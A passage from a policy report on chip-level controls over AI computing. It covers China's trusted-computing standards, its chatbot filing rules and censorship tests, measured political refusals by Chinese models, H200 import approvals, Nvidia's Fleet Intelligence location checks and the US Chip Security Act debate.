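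Chinese versions of trusted computing can also be more forceful than the chip that Safford defended. The *Trusted Computing* documentation for openEuler, an open-source operating system that Huawei started, describes a list of approved software. The system runs only verified programs and automatically blocks anything modified or unrecognised. China also has its own hardware root of trust, the trusted platform control module. *Dual system trusted terminal computing architecture based on TPCM RoT* proposes a computer design based on the module's national standard, GB/T 40650-2021.

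### Control features in Chinese-made servers and accelerators

Huawei makes the Ascend accelerators, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's, and the Kunpeng processors, which are general-purpose server chips. Its public documentation for Kunpeng shows that it already builds several parts of a governed chip into its servers.

Huawei's Kunpeng servers have secure boot, which checks the signature of each piece of system software before it runs, starting from a key that the manufacturer has permanently set with microscopic fuses. According to the Kunpeng documentation, software that Huawei hasn't officially released fails the check, and the server doesn't start. The servers also have trusted boot, which records fingerprints of the software and can sign them for local and remote attestation. Kunpeng's *Trusted Computing Framework* describes a further version based on China's own trusted platform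 control module.

These documents cover servers and their main processors, and don't establish whether Ascend accelerators have their own attestation or licensing functions. However, Huawei has sold AI servers that combine Ascend accelerators with Kunpeng processors. If secure boot stopped such a server from starting, its accelerators would be idle too.

Secure boot would need more features to work as an operating licence. Huawei could refuse to sign new system software for a customer, but the customer's existing software would keep its valid signature and the server would still start. To stop a chosen customer, Huawei would have to add an expiry date and tie each permission to a particular machine. Petrie and Aarne suggest that firmware alone might be enough to add a basic licence to existing accelerators. That could apply here, since Huawei signs the software and answers to the Chinese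 government. The documented features show that a Chinese manufacturer has much of the engineering experience needed to build such a licence, but not that anyone has asked it to.

### Russia's messenger and India's safety app

Two orders from 2025 had very different fates, although both required phone makers to preinstall an app.

Since 1 September 2025, Russia has required new phones and tablets sold there to come with Max, a messenger from the Russian internet company VK. The order extended a law that has required Russian software on new devices since April 2021. In August 2025, the authorities restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, the two messengers that most Russians used. Critics warned that Max would make surveillance easier. Apple and Samsung, the manufacturers with the most power to resist, had stopped official deliveries to Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

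In late November 2025, India's telecommunications department ordered phone makers to preinstall Sanchar Saathi, a government app for reporting fraud and blocking stolen phones. It gave them 90 days and required them to make sure that users couldn't disable the app's functions. The order became public on 1 December. Opposition politicians and privacy groups objected, and the press reported that Apple didn't intend to comply. The government withdrew the order on 3 December, saying that enough people were downloading the app voluntarily.

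### Which orders lasted

Democracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because China retreated too. In China and India, foreign manufacturers had large sales at stake, and the software's intended users heard about it before it reached them. Russia had fewer such companies to persuade. It also gave people a practical reason to use Max by making the alternatives worse, whereas the Chinese ministry offered adults nothing they wanted.

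China's trusted verification requirements draw less public attention than orders to preinstall apps, which every buyer can see. The requirements apply to organisations, serve a security purpose that most of those organisations share, and come with regular testing. This comparison rests on four cases, and reporters tend to notice orders that cause an outcry, so the published record may well make governments look less successful at imposing such controls than they are.

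An order to use governed accelerators would be more like the security standards than like Green Dam. It would apply to a limited number of data-centre operators, many of which, in China, already need official approval for their AI services. Ordinary people would never see the control. If the chips were Chinese, foreign manufacturers and trade officials would also have less reason to object than they had in 2009.

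The owners might still object to the cost. A licensing fault that stopped a large cluster could ruin weeks of work at a company that the government wants to succeed. In 2009 the ministry cited the burden on business as a convenient reason for backing down. A cautious government might therefore begin with universities and other public institutions, as China tried to do after it gave up on consumers. A university couldn't uninstall a licence check built into its accelerators the way staff at the Beijing school could remove Green Dam when it got in their way.

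## China's controls over AI models and cloud services

The Chinese government already controls AI services offered to the public, and it does so without using the chips they run on. A company needs permission to launch a chatbot, cloud companies have to know who their customers are, and the national firewall blocks foreign services such as ChatGPT. The controls are much weaker for a university or firm that runs a model on its own machines for its own purposes.

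### Getting permission to launch a chatbot

Seven Chinese central government bodies issued the basic rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect that August. The most relevant of these bodies is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The rules cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API) that other companies build on. Providers must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, as well as terrorist propaganda, obscenity and false information.

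If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. The Interim Measures don't define the phrase, but a general-purpose chatbot would presumably qualify.

The provider starts with the training data. Since November 2025, a national standard has set out the details (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The standard is formally "recommended", but it is meant to support the filing process. The provider samples each data source and drops any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the data it has collected. In a manual spot check of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% have to be acceptable.

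The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them classed as violations of core socialist values. The others include discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and breaches of privacy. The provider builds banks of test questions about these risks, and the finished model has to pass three tests.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
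| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test keeps a developer from passing with a model that won't discuss China at all. Its questions must cover China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the model has to give acceptable answers about them.

The pass marks are loose enough that a model could answer every sampled question on one forbidden subject, such as separatism, and still pass if it refused nearly all the others. A bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse needs only 20 on each forbidden subject, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 12 on a subject with the minimum number. The model may answer up to 15 of the 300.

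CAC teams also audit models themselves, in addition to companies' own tests, according to a Carnegie Endowment account quoted by Pan and Xu (2026) in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. These audits focus strongly on the models' answers to politically sensitive questions. But the standard's translators at Georgetown University think it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese AI companies are competing so hard.

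Filing the algorithm is a separate step, which China introduced in 2022 for the recommendation systems behind news feeds and video apps. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), companies that supply others with technology for generating synthetic text, voices or images may also have to file. The provider applies through the CAC's local office, and the national office completes the filing. The filing works much like a licence because a provider has to complete it before launch.

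A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model follows a simpler process. It registers with the local office and displays the model's name and its filing or registration number. App stores may become another place to check compliance. Apple has added a page where developers can submit declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

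By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings grew by two-thirds in ten months and registrations more than doubled, so the CAC is evidently not using the process to keep the number of AI services down. The process does give it a list of who offers what to the public, which it can use when it wants to change or stop a service.

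### Filters on phones and higher fines

In July 2026, the CAC for the first time cleared AI models made for phones. The seven included Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI and services from Huawei and Xiaomi, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). Apple is to use Alibaba's Qwen model and work with the Baidu search engine, according to the July digital rights report from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026).

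A model on a phone can work without a connection, so a filter on the company's servers can't check all its answers. The 2025 standard therefore requires a filter on the phone. The user must first activate the service through an official channel. A security module then checks the model's output against a list of keywords and keeps logs. It fetches new keywords whenever the phone is online, and either uploads the logs or lets someone export them.

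This is the closest of China's AI rules to the updatable ruleset of a governed chip. But if the owner doesn't update the model for a long time, the standard calls only for repeated reminders, whereas a chip with an expired licence would stop. The standard's section on phones also doesn't require special hardware to protect the module from the owner.

China's first amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, the main law on computer networks, took effect on 1 January 2026. It added an article on AI, raised fines and extended the law's reach abroad, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the AI article came from proposals by legislators, local governments and members of the public who wanted the law to support innovation and risk prevention. The AI article probably strengthens political control less than the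 fines do, since China Daily reports stricter penalties for network operators that fail to act against prohibited information.

Separate rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, and the government says it is speeding up work on a general AI law, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

### What cloud companies have to do

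An AI laboratory that rents its accelerators depends on a cloud company, which has its own duties as a "network operator" under the Cybersecurity Law.

The original text of China's Cybersecurity Law, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, requires customers to give their real identity for internet access, domain names, phone lines, and services for publishing information or sending messages. Operators may not serve anyone who refuses. The list doesn't explicitly mention renting computing power, but Alibaba Cloud requires real-name registration from customers who rent servers in mainland China.

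Operators must keep network logs for at least six months, according to Eduverse's *China — Cybersecurity Law, as amended 2025 (网络安全法)*. These logs can help the police determine who connected to a server and when. They don't necessarily show what model a customer trained, but a guarantee processor could record and sign that information.

Operators must give the police technical support and hand over information on request. The Interim Measures bar AI providers from collecting unnecessary personal data or illegally sharing users' records, but this protects users more from data brokers than from the police.

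**Cutting off service.** If an AI provider discovers a user doing something illegal, the Interim Measures require it to act, for example by warning or suspending the user. It must also keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. The 2025 standard calls for providers to screen what users type and to announce that they will suspend anyone who repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy content.

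How much a cloud company can see depends on what the customer rents. If the customer uses the company's own model, the company can read every question. If the customer rents a bare server and installs a different model, the company may see little more than network traffic and how heavily the server is being used, unless it inspects what is running on the server. The company can switch off the server in either case.

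Chinese web hosts have applied a permission check of this kind for two decades. A website on a mainland server needs a filing number from the industry ministry, and the host may not connect a site without one. A similar check on cloud tenants would not need a policy key.

### Foreign models and the exemption for private use

China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, according to Pan and Xu, six months before the Interim Measures took effect. The Measures state explicitly that if a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC tells the relevant authorities to take technical measures against it. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves also don't offer their services in mainland China.

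People can get round the block with a VPN, though this may be getting riskier. HRIC reports, citing leaked documents, that the firewall has become much better at recognising particular VPNs. The authorities could then see which VPN someone was using, but not necessarily what that person asked a foreign chatbot.

The exemption for private use is more relevant to governed chips. The Interim Measures don't apply to companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A university can therefore run an American open-weight model on its own cluster without filing it, regardless of the model's output about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Pan and Xu write that the Measures require approval of every Chinese model before release, but that is broader than the text.

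Other laws still apply on campus. The university has to keep network logs like any other operator, and a student could get into trouble for publishing the model's answers. But the university doesn't need the CAC's permission to use its accelerators, and an operating licence would introduce that requirement.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Several studies have measured how Chinese models treat political questions. Pan and Xu used 145 questions based on Human Rights Watch reports, events that Chinese censors had suppressed, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They put each question to four Chinese and five American models in 100 separate conversations. The models dated from 2023 or 2025.

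When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8%. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

Wrong answers are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals, because language models also make things up for reasons unrelated to politics. BaiChuan and ChatGLM got about 8% of the answers completely wrong, within the American models' range of 6 to 10%.

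The gap in refusals was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were not simply more cautious about everything. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before the Interim Measures took effect. But it came from an academic group, which could equally explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu don't claim to show that regulation caused the refusals.

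People may rarely notice the restrictions in ordinary use. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on topics such as free speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

A more recent experiment tested how a request's setting affects refusals. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set abroad and 29% of those set in the fictional place. Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a petition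 in a Canadian city but wouldn't help with the same petition in China.

The four models refused 60% of requests that involved mobilising people, compared with 33% of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused 54% even when the aim was to mobilise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about complaints.

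Those results are for requests in English. For requests in Chinese, the difference between domestic and foreign settings was about 20 percentage points, rather than 62. The models also dodged the question instead of refusing outright in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% of their English ones, and a test that counts only refusals would miss this.

Some of the pattern isn't specific to Chinese developers. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. In the same tests, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance with only eight models (p = 0.24). HRIC cites a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which ten models, some from outside China, refused 34% of requests for political criticism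 involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones.

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. They found a divide between Chinese models aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic users.

Whether a restriction still applies when someone runs a model on their own computer depends on where the developer put it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, using the company's own API. For some topics, the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The message appears to come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, which wouldn't affect someone running a downloaded copy of the model.

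Other restrictions are probably in the model itself. Liu and colleagues tested two smaller open-weight models, one Chinese and one American, which together refused 37% of requests set in China and 22% of those set abroad. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of the model from that of the software serving it. A developer can train a model to avoid a topic, and every downloaded copy will avoid it at first. But the developer can't change a copy once it has been downloaded, and whoever has it can retrain it or choose a different model.

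### Enforcement against companies, users and universities

Most of the documented enforcement is against companies. The CAC ran a campaign against misuse of AI from April to July 2025. According to the CAC's account, quoted by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, while 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. In the first phase of a similar campaign in 2026, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to Merits & Tree. Those totals don't show how much of the material was political.

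In January 2026, an appeal court heard what Merits & Tree's January *人工智能月刊* (2026) describes as China's first case of an AI service provider receiving a criminal sentence over obscene content. The case is not evidence of political repression, but a government can build up its legal powers over AI companies through cases like this that few people would object to.

Authorities have acted against individual users mainly for what they published. In May 2023, police in Gansu province announced that they had detained a man for using ChatGPT to write false news stories about a train crash. The police didn't need any control over ChatGPT to detain him, and the block on it hadn't stopped him from using it.

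There is no well-known case of a Chinese university losing its computing power or its models for political reasons. The exemption for private use gives the CAC little occasion to act against a university. Most Chinese universities are also public institutions, so officials can discipline them through their budgets and leadership without leaving a record involving AI.

### Who operates each control, and what it misses

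The CAC makes many of the decisions, but companies do most of the daily work. This affects how precisely the state can aim each control.

| Control | Who operates it | Whom it can single out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and registration | CAC and its local offices | A service or its provider | Models for research or internal use |
| Restrictions trained into a model | Model developer | Topics, not people | Retrained models and most foreign ones |
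| Screening and suspending users | AI service provider | An account holder | People who run their own models |
| Identity checks, logs and disconnection | Cloud company, sometimes at the authorities' request | A named tenant | Machines that the user owns |
| Blocking foreign services | CAC and network operators | A service, and perhaps people who use VPNs | Models that people have already downloaded |
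| Filters on phones | Provider of the phone's AI service | Users whose logs reach the provider | Other models, and devices that stay offline |

Almost none of the controls in the table apply to an open-weight model running on a private machine. A licence requirement built into the chips would extend control to models running on a cluster in a university or company building, though probably not to those on a gaming computer.

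### Would China extend its controls to the chip?

China has repeatedly extended its rules on online content to new technology. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic media and chatbots in 2023, and AI companions and AI on phones by 2026. The phone rules are the best evidence that officials would be willing to put controls in hardware that people own. When models began to run on users' devices, the drafters of the phone standard put a filter, a log and an update channel on those devices too.

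The people who would have to design a chip control already help write China's AI rules. The 2025 standard's drafters include Huawei's cloud company, the AI chip designer Enflame and a research institute of the police ministry. But the standard sets no requirements for chips, and the Interim Measures mention them only to encourage innovation and the use of "safe and reliable" ones.

The exemption for private use is the main evidence against expecting the government to extend its controls. For more than three years, the government could have ordered universities and companies to register their internal models under the filing system, which would not have required new hardware. Officials seem to have accepted that researchers can use uncensored models in private, presumably because they want Chinese AI to advance. A licence that could stop a laboratory's chips would put that goal at risk.

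China may also not need controls built into chips. Officials can have a provider change or shut down a public service, and have a cloud company disconnect a customer. Both methods work on any chip, including smuggled ones. They depend on companies obeying, but Chinese companies have strong reasons to obey. Staff at a cloud company can also consider context that a chip can't.

This argument is convincing for public services and rented computing. It is weaker for firms and universities that own their accelerators, because officials would have to give orders to the people they wanted to restrain. A private laboratory could promise to stop a project but continue it, and a licence would make that much harder.

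China's present controls suggest that the state would be willing to use chips for political control but is in no hurry to. It seems to care most about what reaches the public, which it can already control in other ways. Ending the exemption for internal use would be a much stronger sign that it might use chips this way than another rule for chatbots, because the government would then have a law to enforce on machines that no cloud company can switch off.

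## Chip purchase approvals and location checks now in force

The Chinese government decides who may import foreign AI chips, which gives it some control even over firms that have their own data centres. The United States decides who may export those chips to China, and has begun asking for proof of where its chips end up. Both governments can block a sale, but neither is known to have switched off a chip after delivery.

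### China's complaint about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for China, making it slow enough to meet the American export limits of the time. In July 2025, a few weeks after the Trump administration reversed a restriction on selling it, China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks". The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had any backdoors.

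The idea of American chips that report their location was already public, since Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act that May.

In August, Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Cyberspace Administration of China reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

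It is hard to tell how sincere the security complaint was. A year later, the government let several companies buy the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip from the same generation as the H20. If officials had firmly believed that Nvidia could switch off such chips, they probably would not have let China's leading AI companies depend on them, though the government did keep the purchases small.

### How a company gets permission to buy an H200

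A Chinese company needs permission from both the American and Chinese governments to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and American officials have considered applications case by case since January 2026. They cleared ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips travel through the United States so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

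The Chinese government took longer. In July 2026, it told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to say how many chips it needed and why. Officials were still working out the total, which could be under 200,000. A single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Applicants would also have to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do, according to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*

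ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200 deliveries in August under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*).

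If all ten companies had an allowance of 100,000, the United States had approved up to a million chips. China was considering at most a fifth of that, and a company that had received 10,000 chips had a tenth of its allowance. So for most of 2026, the Chinese government was stricter than the American one about letting these chips into China.

The arrangement may already be over. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Reuters reports that she didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

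### Does political standing decide who gets chips?

An official who reads these applications learns which companies want more computing power, how much they want and what it is for. With that information, the government could reward loyal companies and hold back others.

There is no public evidence that it has done so. The companies named in press reports are China's largest internet firms and its best-known AI start-up, as one would expect if officials simply wanted the leading developers to train better models. Analysts quoted by Feng describe the approvals as a compromise that eases a shortage while Chinese chipmakers catch up. The earlier delays also have an industrial explanation, because officials feared that an influx of American processors would hurt those chipmakers.

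Alibaba is a partial test. Its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020, and within weeks they had stopped the stock market listing of its affiliate, Ant Group. Alibaba was nevertheless among the first companies told they could buy H200s. But Xi Jinping had met Ma and other business leaders in February 2025, so the quarrel was probably over before the approval. The approval therefore doesn't show how a company would fare during such a dispute.

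The government hasn't published its criteria or a list of refusals. If officials refused a company for political reasons, they might tell it that a Chinese chip was good enough for its needs, and the company would have little to gain from complaining to a reporter. Stronger evidence would be a refusal soon after a company clashed with officials, while competitors with similar needs were getting chips.

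The condition that most of the chips stay abroad is mild evidence against a political motive. A government that wanted to control companies through their accelerators would presumably prefer to have the machines where its police could reach them. (It can still put pressure on the managers, who mostly live in China.)

Import approval is also a weaker tool than an operating licence, because officials can withhold it only before the chips arrive. If a company later falls out with the government, officials can refuse its next order, but they need some other power to stop it from using the chips it already has.

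### A blacklisted university with H200s

Universities aren't among the approved buyers named in the press, but some have obtained the chips anyway. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes purchases by Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. The university researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. It has been on the US Entity List since 2001, and since 2019 US policy has been to deny most licences to supply it.

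In October 2026, the university bought two H200s for its management school from a Chinese reseller for 874,700 yuan. It also rented access to many more. In January, its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, worth about 441,000 yuan each, for access to servers with eight H200s. If each contract covered one server, renting a chip cost about 7,900 yuan a month, and the price of buying one would have paid for more than four and a half years of renting.

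In April, one of the university's institutes also rented at least 24 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for engineering simulations. The chips could have been imported legally before the United States restricted the A100 in 2022.

The H200s in the January contracts are harder to explain, because the first deliveries under China's import licences came in August, when the seven months would have been nearly over. The rented chips therefore either had entered China some other way or were in a data centre abroad.

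Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutions buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips through Chinese suppliers. The records don't show how common this is. The United States can't decide which Chinese universities use its chips once a reseller or cloud company has them.

The records don't show whether the Chinese government had approved these chips. The university published the October purchase on its own website, so the government apparently didn't make it hide them. But Northwestern Polytechnical belongs to the industry ministry and works for the military, which makes it exceptionally well connected for a university. A university that officials distrusted could try the same resellers, but only until someone told them to stop selling to it.

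### What Nvidia and the American government can find out

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 3 December 2026). The committee's chair, Tim Scott, complained of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Three measures are meant to deal with these problems, and one is still a bill.

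**Fleet Intelligence** is monitoring software that Nvidia announced in December 2025. It shows customers where their GPUs are around the world, tracks the GPUs' condition and uses cryptography to verify their integrity, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia originally described it as optional and read-only, meaning it can report on a GPU but can't change how the GPU works.

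On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. They will have to use it to show the identity and location of their chips to auditors from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia didn't give a start date. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the world total.

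Within a year, a voluntary form of verification became a condition of doing business, without any new law. A neocloud that declined verification would presumably find it hard to buy more chips. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's view that the wider overhaul departs from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026 to stop people who can't legally buy advanced chips from using them over the internet. Companies now need a licence to export such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. A sales executive at a company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that buyers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". The January rules for H200 exports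 to China also require safeguards against remote use by blacklisted organisations and the military.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. According to CSIS, the original bill of May 2025 required location checks within 180 days. It also called for a study of further features, such as tamper resistance and the ability to slow a chip down, which the government could have made compulsory within two years.

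The later House committee version is looser. Instead of inspections, the Commerce Department could rely on company statements or a signal that each GPU sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America. Rehman objects that inspections only have to be "periodic", which would let owners move chips before inspectors arrived.

On 3 December, Tim Scott signalled his support for adding the chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the bills' supporters needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law soon. The same package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

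| Control | Information it produces | Who receives it | Can it disable a chip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's H200 approvals | How many chips a company wants, and why | Chinese officials | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | Identity, location and condition of GPUs | The customer, Nvidia's service and US auditors | No, according to Nvidia |
| US remote-access rule | Licence applications and checks on customers | Exporters, cloud companies and BIS | No, but a customer may lose access |
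| Chip Security Act (not yet law) | Location or inventory records | Exporters and the Commerce Department | It doesn't require this |

### The argument over kill switches

A few days after the CAC summoned Nvidia, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post against putting kill switches in chips. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit a remote off switch, and that it would make customers lose trust in American technology. He wrote that people accept remote locking on their phones because they control it, whereas a switch built into a chip would be permanent and outside the owner's control.

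Reber and CSIS both compare the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Government agencies would have held its keys so that investigators could decode calls. In 1994, the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption without giving the government usable access. European and Asian companies advertised alternatives, and the plan failed.

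The bill's supporters reply that they aren't asking for a kill switch. In 2025 they told CSIS's side of the debate that the bill covers only data-centre GPUs, and that location checks neither slow a chip down nor collect data about its users. According to CSIS, the original draft prohibited features that could disable a chip "without due process". Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, says exported chips should carry a tag that shows which country they go to.

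The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, has called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. CSIS's estimates suggest that cost isn't the obstacle. A firmware update for location checks would cost less than $1 million, and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, designing a leading AI chip costs at least $500 million.

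Nvidia's argument is strong against an off switch with a single master key, because stealing that key could put every chip at risk. It is much weaker against a location report. But the supporters' answer applies only to this bill, and some of them want to go further. According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate and would have that licence checked before they could connect. This would put the operating licence, until now an idea in design papers, into a bill before Congress.

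### Could a host government get the data?

No government is known to have demanded Fleet Intelligence data, but a neocloud in an authoritarian country would find it difficult to refuse.

From the records, the government could learn which GPUs the company has and where they are. It probably knows some of this already, having approved the building and its power supply. A chip's location also reveals little about its use. According to CSIS, critics of the Chip Security Act say a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The data would be most useful for finding smaller owners or checking whether a company had left some of its machines off an official register.

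Customer records are more dangerous. A cloud company that has to keep out blacklisted organisations must check who is using its machines, and those checks could also help local police find the machines a critic is using. Thailand, one of the five countries in the remote-access rule, imprisons people for insulting the monarchy. A Thai cloud company would normally already know who pays it, but thorough checks would make it harder for a customer to hide behind a reseller.

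China could also use its Data Security Law to block location reports from leaving the mainland or to inspect them first. The law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval.

Critics cited by CSIS warn that a government that controls the network could also try to falsify the reports with VPNs or artificial delays. A VPN can fool a check that relies on internet addresses. Delays are less useful against a landmark server, because they couldn't make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Singapore. A missing reply wouldn't prove smuggling, since some data centres have no outside connection and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once.

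### Would other countries accept chips with keys held abroad?

In the H20 dispute, China objected to the possibility that a foreign company or government could track or disable the chips. But its own security standards already call for hardware-backed checks on software, so it might well accept governed chips if it held the keys itself. That makes domestic production a more likely route for China than a licence shared with the United States. CSIS expects China to present even limited American tracking as a reason to rely on its own chipmakers.

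Most other countries have less choice. CSIS compares them to countries buying the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or scaled back plans to buy it, partly because they worry about American control through its software. CSIS thinks chip companies in Europe and Israel could benefit from similar worries. That may be optimistic, because none of these companies sells a serious alternative to Nvidia's chips for large training runs, and many countries still buy the F-35.

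Companies that need computing power seem willing to accept a lot to get chips. The sales executive with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his firm would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped get GPUs approved. Chinese internet companies wanted H200s a year after their regulator warned of backdoors in the H20.

Governments may be harder to persuade, particularly to accept an off switch. A location report can embarrass a country that tolerates smuggling, but the country's hospitals and banks could lose their AI systems if a foreign licensor refused to renew the chips' licences. If Foster's proposal covered exported chips, the United States might have to decide whether to share control of licensing with governments that imprison their critics.

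## What chip controls would add to powers states already have

An authoritarian government with a say in chip licensing would already have police, courts, tax inspectors and control over permits and university budgets. It can arrest a critic, seize a server or tell a cloud company to close an account. In *Digital Technology's Evolving Role in Politics, Protest and Repression* (2021), an interview for the United States Institute of Peace, Feldstein sorts digital repression into five kinds: surveillance, censorship, manipulation and disinformation, internet shutdowns, and persecution of particular users. Refusing someone a chip licence is most like a shutdown, except that it affects one owner instead of a whole region. The harm would depend on how much computing the target uses and who owns the machines.

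### Dissidents need very little hardware

People can use AI to write, translate and look things up through a hosted chatbot on a phone. If they don't trust the chatbot's provider, they can run an open-weight model privately on ordinary hardware.

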